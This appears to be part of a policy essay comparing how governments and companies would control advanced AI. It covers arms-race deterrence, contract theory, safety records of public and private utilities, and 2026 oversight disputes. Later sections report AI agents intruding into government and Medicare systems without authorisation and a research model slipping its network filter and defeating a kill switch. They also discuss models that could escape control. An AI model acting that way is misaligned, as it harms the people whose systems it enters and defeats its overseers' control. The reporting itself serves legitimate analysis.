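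Trust would probably require inspections, but inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an enemy. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman cite their research and accept that the problem would doom a treaty on AI in general, because military and civilian uses look alike. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence, since a superintelligence project would need conspicuously large data centres that a state could keep apart from its other military systems. That distinction looks weaker in late 2026, when companies develop their most powerful models for ordinary customers as well as for governments. Katzke and Futerman also concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a project harder to detect.

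### Whether there is a race at all

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Its three risks are losing the race, war and loss of control, and it mentions only briefly that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that states have reason to race, while the newer paper doubts that both superpowers are racing. It finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and notes that Washington has let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But it warns that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

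The paper also expresses less confidence that a race would lead to a preventive war. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that seems harmless. This weakens the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race could lead to war, which depends on leaders being well informed. The danger would return if leaders could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States might fight anyway.

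Supporters of racing also make a safety argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down and get safety right at the critical moment. A leader could use that time to lower p in the rule, but only if it were willing to give up some of its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

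### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that states' fear of one another could restrain them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a counterpart to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. Sabotage could mean corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, striking data centres. A state that expects to lose its project before it succeeds has less reason to start one. They present this as a situation that may soon exist anyway, and say they are not calling for attacks.

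The threat works only if each state knows what would trigger an attack and its rivals can see when it crosses that line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise finds that states would struggle to follow one another's progress. Monitoring is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons because a decisive breakthrough might be a better algorithm, which satellites cannot photograph.

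For deterrence to work, sabotage must also be able to stop a project, which MIRI doubts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that projects would also need enough computer security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the technology, but not enough to keep out a rival government. A state that secured its models properly would therefore weaken deterrence, and its rivals might see the improvement as preparation for a sprint.

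*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects harder to police. If rivals kept threatening each other, the conflict could escalate, and states unable to carry out cyberattacks might see few alternatives to force. The paper also acknowledges that deterrence could allow time for safety research, and that an unrestrained race could escalate too.

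In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed the idea, so it is sensible to make those threats more stable. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates a new danger, but it does not show that the threats can be made stable, which most of the critics doubt.

### Why a state might still be more careful than a company

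Officials decide how much risk a state takes, and they can be out of office when the damage arrives. This weakens the best reason to expect more care from a state, which is that it bears more of the harm and so should be more cautious as the death toll grows. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face a four-year election cycle, which can reward choices that harm the country in the long run. Short terms do not always favour racing, since an official who ignores the distant future also ignores a rival's distant victory. They favour it when fear of a rival wins votes now and an accident would come later. If officials ignore half of the accident risk because it falls after the next election, their limit in the first example doubles from 20% to 40%.

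Secrecy makes this worse because voters cannot punish officials for a risk they don't know about, and outside scientists cannot correct an estimate of p without seeing it. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to push development out of public view, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* contains the same prediction.

A state also has little reason to count harm to foreigners. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows that, with two players, each counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, which is half the total. If the state in the first example gave an equal loss in the rival country the same weight as its own, its limit would fall from 20% to 10%, and counting the rest of the world would lower it further. In this respect, a state is better than a purely profit-driven company mainly for the people inside its borders.

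Another advantage is that a government does not need revenue from AI. It can fund a project from taxes and pause it without losing customers or alarming investors, so it largely escapes the commercial pressures described in the previous section. But fear of a rival can replace those pressures, and the state's decision rule applies whether or not it sells a product. A secret project also has no customers to complain when a model deceives them. Governments also care about business. The US decision to allow H200 exports may show that the government is not racing, but it may also show that sales sometimes outweigh security.

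States can also negotiate limits that bind every company on their territory. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took a small step toward this in September 2026. They agreed to hold talks by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November that the dialogue had begun.

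These are agreements to talk, and neither limits what anyone may build. The two governments also described the subject differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua's bulletin called it artificial intelligence. Analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the countries share a risk but that competition looms. Any real limit would also have to survive changes of leadership and overcome both militaries' reluctance to admit inspectors.

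Sharing safety techniques requires less of the two sides. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends sharing methods for aligning AI in the same way, because no state gains when its rival loses control of an AI system. Even a government that cares only about its own people has a reason to share, since a disaster abroad could reach them. But it must be willing to publish the methods, which is harder if they reveal how its best systems work.

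## Whether private or public operators of dangerous technology have been safer

Companies and governments have both run power plants, waterworks and prisons for decades, and their records offer some evidence about how each might handle advanced AI. In studies of similar facilities in the United States, private operators have mostly done as well as public ones or better, at least under regulators who could punish them. But these comparisons are based on frequent, minor failures, so they are weak evidence about catastrophes.

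### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so. The choice matters only because contracts cannot describe everything the government wants. If they could, the government could demand the same service from its own employees or a company. A prison contract can set the number of meals and the hours of guard training, but it cannot describe every situation in which a guard may use force.

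In their model, a manager can work on two kinds of change that the contract does not mention. Effort e goes into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i goes into raising quality, which is worth β(i) after its own costs. Society does best when the manager chooses e and i to maximise:

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps the whole saving while the public bears the loss of quality. To profit from an improvement, however, it must negotiate a higher price with the government, and the model splits that gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises:

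c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

A public manager needs the government's approval for either change, so the damage b(e) counts in the negotiation. But the manager receives only part of any gain, and maximises:

(λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the manager is to replace. If λ is low, the government can use most of the manager's ideas without the manager, who then has little reason to come up with them. As a result, companies cut costs too much, while public managers put too little effort into both kinds of change. In this model, a company is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower.

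Some invented numbers show how the balance shifts. Suppose that cost-cutting saves 20√e, quality work adds 20√i, and λ is ½. The total gain to society then depends on how much unwritten damage comes with each dollar saved:

| Damage per dollar saved | Gain with a company | Gain with a public manager |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 155 | 79 |
| 50 cents | 75 | 55 |
| 90 cents | −5 | 44 |

The company is the better choice until the damage reaches about 63 cents per dollar. If the public manager is irreplaceable (λ = 1), that threshold falls to 33 cents, because the manager then works as hard on quality as the company does.

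Hart and colleagues find that public provision is clearly better only if cost-cutting does large damage and, in addition, either quality improvements are unimportant or public employees have about as much incentive as a company to pursue them. Corruption in government purchasing strengthens the case for public provision, since a bribed politician may sell a contract too cheaply, but patronage weakens it, since politicians may create public jobs to win votes.

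Prisons fit the conditions for public provision fairly well. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, mostly because they paid guards less. Over 15 months in Tennessee, one private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators still rated all three highly and thought the prisons might have recorded injuries differently, so the gap in injuries is suggestive evidence at best.

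### AI safety as unwritten work

Much AI safety work falls into the same kind of gap. A contract can require a developer to run listed tests before releasing a model, but specifying how thoroughly staff should look for a failure nobody has thought of, or how long they should spend on a strange result when the launch date is near, is much harder. A developer could skimp on both and still meet the contract. The damage could also far exceed the savings, a case that Hart and colleagues rule out by assumption. A government that spotted such a shortcut could pay the developer to drop it, but that would reward developers for inventing dangerous shortcuts.

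This favours public control, but safety also depends heavily on new ideas, and in the model companies have an advantage there only if somebody pays for the ideas. In the model, the government buys each improvement. An AI company sells mainly to customers, who cannot easily judge how safe an AI system is and have little reason to pay to protect strangers. If nobody paid the company in the example for better quality, it would stop working on quality, and the threshold would fall from 63 cents to about 11 cents.

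The main version of the model also assumes that the government wants what society wants. A public manager must ask permission to cut corners, but this protects people only if the official who gives permission cares about the harm. An official who fears that a rival state will build superintelligence first may approve the same shortcuts a company would take.

Hart and colleagues favour private manufacturers for weapons, because a government can write performance requirements into the contract and because innovation matters so much. They would keep armies and nuclear weapons public. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him early, but it would have to wait for a company to break its contract before acting, which might be too late. The distinction between making and commanding weapons is harder to apply to advanced AI, because the company that makes a model often runs it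 too.

### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

The model does not determine which owner is safer in practice. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) tested this with two American laws that apply to both public and private operators. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of those utilities.

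They adjusted for differences between states and years, for the size of each facility, and for the income, unemployment and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county. Public operators broke the rules more often:

| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | 9% more likely |
| "High-priority" breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely |
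| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
| Monitoring and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more |
| Fine after a Clean Air Act breach | 20% less likely |
| Any sanction after a Clean Air Act breach | 1% less likely (not significant) |
| Formal action against a water utility | 3% less likely (not significant) |

Both gaps in air-pollution compliance are about one percentage point, because most facilities obey the law in most years, though the gaps look larger in relative terms. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the analysis from plants and hospitals to every kind of large facility, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

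They attribute this to politics. A private utility can usually pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public one needs politicians to approve higher prices or spending. Regulators also have less power over a public body, because a fine takes money from the public they serve and they cannot easily close a town's only waterworks. A public agency can even get the rules changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over the effect of its Tellico Dam on an endangered species, then won an exemption from Congress. A national-security AI project would probably have more political support than a dam.

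Later research on water partly supports and partly contradicts this finding. Fu, Liu and Swallow's *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020) also found more health-related violations among public systems. But *Approximating Community Water System Service Areas* found that in Virginia, monitoring and reporting violations were 90% more likely in private systems, and ownership had no significant effect on health violations. Utility size may explain some of the conflict, because Konisky and Teodoro left out small utilities, and a company with a few hundred customers may struggle with paperwork that a large one handles easily.

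The federal database that such studies use has inaccurate or outdated information about who owns each water utility, according to *Private Water Utilities*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference between private and public utilities, but mistakes that are more common in badly run utilities could create a false one.

Comparing the same waterworks before and after a sale avoids some of these difficulties. In *Privatization and Quality*, Sorensen Montoya (2024) hand-collected records of municipal systems that companies had bought in four states, and compared changes in their water with changes in similar systems that stayed public. Private ownership led to about 1.4 fewer violations, a large fall relative to the sample average of 1.17. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20%, and an index of those posing an immediate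 threat to health fell by 30%. The contaminant indexes are better evidence than a count of violations alone, because a utility can avoid a costly health violation by not taking the sample that would reveal it.

State regulation may have helped. Every system in the study that went private came under rate-of-return regulation, which lets a utility earn a set return on the capital it invests. This gives the company a reason to buy new pipes and treatment equipment, perhaps more than it needs. The buyers were also often larger than the towns that sold to them and could draw on more experts. Customers may have paid for the improvement, since private systems tend to charge more. No similar regulation lets an AI company earn a guaranteed return on its safety spending.

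### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to advanced AI because a rare accident can do enormous harm. Starting in the late 1990s, as American electricity markets opened to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

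*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this with the same kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences. It compared changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, which removes nationwide trends. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Their workers received less radiation, and the reactors produced more electricity.

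The likely reason is that safety shutdowns cost owners a lot of money. A finished plant was much cheaper to run than the fossil-fuel plants it competed with, so it made a large profit every day it operated. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warns that this incentive works only if a strict regulator can close an unsafe plant. An owner whose plant is about to close permanently has less future profit to protect and might skip repairs.

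In a later replication, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results give no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, which was the original fear.

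A larger problem for the comparison with governments is that most of the sellers were also companies. Karney explains in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) that these sales moved plants from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers. The study is therefore mainly about how much a company gains from keeping its plant running. It suggests that the profit motive can support safety when an accident quickly costs the owner money, but it cannot show that a government would have run the reactors worse.

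Incentives can change under public ownership as well. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites research on Indian states that transferred their coal plants to autonomous state-owned companies. Unplanned outages fell by 25% without any private owner. This is evidence about reliability, however, and coal plants carry no risk of a nuclear meltdown.

None of these studies measures the risk of a catastrophe directly. Hausman assumes that the risk of disaster rises with the number of minor incidents, which is plausible for a reactor, where a series of small faults can end in a meltdown. The assumption is less certain for AI, because a developer could become very good at preventing everyday errors, since they annoy customers, while doing little about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control.

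### Lists of disasters

Military programmes have had some alarming accidents. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's role until 1992. In 1961, an American B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through several of the steps needed to explode. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, though none caused a nuclear explosion.

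Companies have killed far more people than died at Sverdlovsk. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, killed thousands. Managers had earlier switched off a refrigeration unit that kept the toxic chemical cool, the kind of cost-cutting that Hart and colleagues worry about. Leaded petrol harmed people more slowly. Companies sold it from the 1920s, although doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

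Choosing different cases for such a list can easily change which operators look safer. Governments look worse if the list leaves out leaded petrol and includes the 1975 collapse of China's state-built Banqiao dam, which killed tens of thousands of people. Secrecy also keeps some cases off the list. The Sverdlovsk leak eventually became public, but nobody outside a secret programme can know how many smaller leaks went unreported. This makes governments look safer than they are, although companies hide accidents too.

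Records are incomplete even in an open, closely supervised industry. According to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, France has only about 15% of the world's operating reactors, but its operators report about 12,000 events a year, 600 to 800 of them significant for safety. Few or none appear in the international database of nuclear events. A researcher who used that database to compare countries' safety would mostly be comparing their reporting habits.

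The effect of ownership on safety is also hard to separate from the effect of technology. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* traces Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to internal failures that human error made worse, and Fukushima to an earthquake and tsunami. A private utility ran Three Mile Island, the Soviet state ran Chernobyl, and an investor-owned company ran Fukushima. Chernobyl was by far the deadliest, but its reactor lacked the full containment building that limited the release at Three Mile Island. One could blame that design on state ownership, Soviet secrecy, or engineering choices that a private firm might also have made.

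Some of the cases involved both private and state owners. Indian state-controlled institutions held shares in the company that ran the Bhopal plant. Algeria, where the state owns the oil industry, was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

A fair comparison also requires knowing how much dangerous activity each side carried out. If governments had three disasters in a combined 300 years of running laboratories and companies had one in 50, governments would have more disasters but half the rate. For most secret weapons programmes, outsiders don't know how much activity there was. The comparison is even harder when disasters are rare, because a clean record can be consistent with an unacceptably high risk. The world has gone about 80 years without an accidental nuclear war, but even if the chance had been 3.7% every year, there would still have been a 5% chance of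 avoiding one for all 80 years.

### Corporations, governments and arsenals

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, used the record of corporations to question the standard case for fearing advanced AI. That case holds that a system much more capable than any person, with aims that differ from ours, would probably destroy humanity or gradually take control of the future. Grace pointed out that corporations already fit much of this description, since they can do things no individual can and their pursuit of profit often conflicts with other people's interests. Yet most people don't expect a corporation to wipe out humanity, so greater capability and different aims may not be enough to make that outcome likely.

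One reply is that she should have examined governments instead of companies. If the danger is power combined with different aims, the most powerful organisations are the most relevant, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also seized enormous power over their own people, with disastrous results. Judged by what could have happened, their record is much more frightening than that of corporations.

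It is still unclear whether that record supports the standard case. No government has ever ruled the whole world, and none has lasted forever. Governments are supposed to protect their citizens, and they have kept nuclear weapons for deterrence without using them in war since 1945. An AI system might have no comparable duty or fear of retaliation.

The comparison is also unfair to governments in one respect. Companies have no nuclear arsenals partly because governments forbid them, and some might have built them if they could. Companies have caused less harm while subject to states more powerful than they were. A company whose AI could defeat an army would no longer be in that position, so the past behaviour of oil firms and carmakers would be a poor guide to what it might do.

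## Who can stop a company and who can stop a government

A government can stop a company with its courts, police and, as a last resort, army, but only a government's own institutions or other states can stop a government. This is the main difference between the two kinds of controller, and it suggests state-controlled AI is harder to restrain. But the power to give orders helps only if someone knows what to forbid, and that knowledge was often missing in 2026.

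To stop a dangerous project, outsiders have to find out about it, judge that it is dangerous, order a halt and enforce the order. If each step has some chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that oversight fails is:

1 − (finding out × judging × ordering × enforcing)

Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out, an 80% chance of judging correctly, and a 90% chance of success at each of the last two steps. Oversight then fails 81% of the time. Making the last two steps certain would lower the failure rate only to 76%, while doubling the chance of finding out would lower it to 61%.

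### The four steps compared

| Step | Stopping a company | Stopping a government |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Reporting laws, securities filings, evaluators, staff, the press | Legislative inquiries, inspectors, leaks, the press |
| Judging | Regulators, courts, evaluators | Legislatures and courts, which often defer on security |
| Ordering a halt | Regulators and courts | Courts, new laws, budget cuts, voters at the next election |
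| Enforcing | Fines, seizures, police | Mostly the government's own willingness to obey |

Disclosure laws help with the first step. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Securities law requires a company to disclose more when it sells shares to the public. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risk factors, including possible existential risks to humanity. The company has since filed its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). But these filings exist to protect investors' money, so a company that has accurately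 described a danger has met its duty to investors and may go on creating that danger.

Governments face different checks. Legislators can demand documents and refuse funding. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, can examine secret programmes, but the president can dismiss them. Donald Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate them. Voters can remove a whole government, though only on fixed dates.

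Classification weakens all of these checks because it hides the evidence. Laws on AI also tend to exempt military uses. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private organisations. A private contractor's targeting system is therefore exempt, but the Act applies if a police force starts using the same system. The EU reasons that national security belongs to its member states and that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. National parliaments and courts have to oversee the exempt systems, just as Congress has to oversee the lawful federal activity that SB 53 leaves out.

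### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which uses the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February, although the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either banned purpose.

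On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to firms from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither man cited any legal authority. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (Venable, 2026) reports that Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That went far beyond keeping Claude out of military systems.

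OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract within hours. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but wrote references to existing surveillance laws and autonomous-weapons policies into the contract. It also kept the right to build technical limits, including classifiers that would refuse requests that crossed its red lines. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI replied that the Pentagon can change its own policies on autonomous weapons whenever it likes. He thought the contract seemed to bind the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law, but outsiders could not be sure without the full text, which OpenAI said government rules barred it from publishing because the contract was classified.

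Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. She also blocked the wider government ban. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war.

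Anthropic won again in California in August, when the court found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld the designation it was reviewing, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

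The litigation shows that courts can restrain a government on AI, since one court did, but also that they can be slow. Even a victory in the appeals court would have come more than three weeks after the 180-day removal deadline, which expired on 2 September.

Secrecy could have kept the Washington case out of court, because the law at issue bars federal courts from reviewing actions taken under it if the government limits disclosure of its decision. A Lawfare analysis argued that this bar may cover only the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had other ways around it. The judges did hear the case. But Anthropic knew what had happened to it and could afford to sue. Officials who objected to a project inside a government laboratory would probably have neither advantage.

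### Whether a company may refuse

Supporters of government authority argue that elected leaders answer to voters and company executives do not. Altman said he was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives more than officials accountable to Congress. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, said that a defence company that goes beyond what the law requires when choosing its customers wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He made the same objection to Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage.

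Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He claimed only that Anthropic need not supply a product for two particular purposes, not that it should set military policy. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting his refusal.

Altman also reserved the right to refuse. According to Semafor, he pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. He called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". He and Amodei therefore agree that a company may sometimes refuse an elected government, but they differ over when it should and how much protection a contract can give.

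A company's refusal takes little power from voters when the government can buy from another company. The Pentagon lost Anthropic's cooperation but quickly gained OpenAI's, and Elon Musk's xAI also reached a deal. Luckey's objection would be much stronger if one company had the only capable model, a possibility The Strategist raises, because an executive who refused a request would then be making national policy.

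Besides refusal, Katsas's argument concerns a supplier's ability to alter a model after the army depends on it. This ability gives an unelected company power over military operations. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by testing each update before installing it, without forcing the company to drop its usage limits.

The case for deferring to government also depends on the law being adequate. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, admitted that the company could not stop an agency from buying commercially available data. Phone-location records bought this way can reveal a great deal about citizens, and the law on their use remains unclear. Luckey could fairly reply that Congress should clarify it. Until Congress does, a contract allowing "any lawful use" leaves much of the decision to the officials who want the data, so a supplier can reasonably ask for stricter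 limits.

### Withdrawing a model by export order

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could stop a company. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government review of the most capable models and explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both.

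Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company that serves the public online cannot easily check every user's nationality, which may be why a ban on foreigners ended access for everyone. Both models became available again on 1 July.

The order also influenced Anthropic's rivals. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Stratfor. The administration approved a broad release in July.

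In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. In a related Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner worries that a president could secretly abuse the system by approving a friendly company's model and holding back its competitor's, or by giving one political party early access before an election. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

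Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary preapproval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the June action as arbitrary and suggests that the earlier feud was behind it. According to the same article, Anthropic itself accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases.

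In this case the government was effective at issuing and enforcing orders, but it had relied on Anthropic to reveal what the model could do. The government's judgement is the weakest point, because outsiders cannot check it. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the benchmark the executive order requires for measuring cyber capabilities is classified. Outsiders could therefore struggle to distinguish an official who blocked a safe model for political reasons from one who blocked a dangerous model for good reasons.

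Withdrawal also worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), neither the developer nor the government can take back every copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls must therefore act at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government little room to regulate such models.

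### Companies policing themselves

Three months after the export order, the same administration took a much lighter approach. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The standards encourage companies to control their models during training, assign a team to prevent intrusions and hire an outside auditor.

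Under the accord, the auditor reports to an independent committee, but according to Görgen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said this means each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" without saying what they would be. The accord could still help directors who want to know more about their own company, but it does not change who can give a company orders or enforce them.

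The government had a strong reason to ask for more. OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC in the middle of the year. The company had not noticed the intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory. In June, another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

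These governments had ample power to act against the company, but they could not use it on incidents they did not know about. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that voluntary reports were insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, with power to investigate serious incidents. Such a law would help governments learn of incidents, which was the weakest step in the oversight of companies in 2026. But a company cannot report intrusions it has overlooked, so investigators would also need access to its records.

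OpenAI carried out all four steps on itself in its pause from 20 September to 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that an internal research model had found a gap in the filter that restricted which internet addresses it could reach, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The model reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

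A company can halt its own work faster than any outside body can, but only when its managers want to. OpenAI later cut its frontier training off from the internet, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). In November, OpenAI wrote that a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But according to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, staff had warned managers about poor monitoring months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, and managers told them that tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

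### What an outside evaluator can see

Independent evaluators could narrow the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know. METR, a non-profit, tests advanced AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. On 20 October 2026, it published its assessment of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report.

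Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

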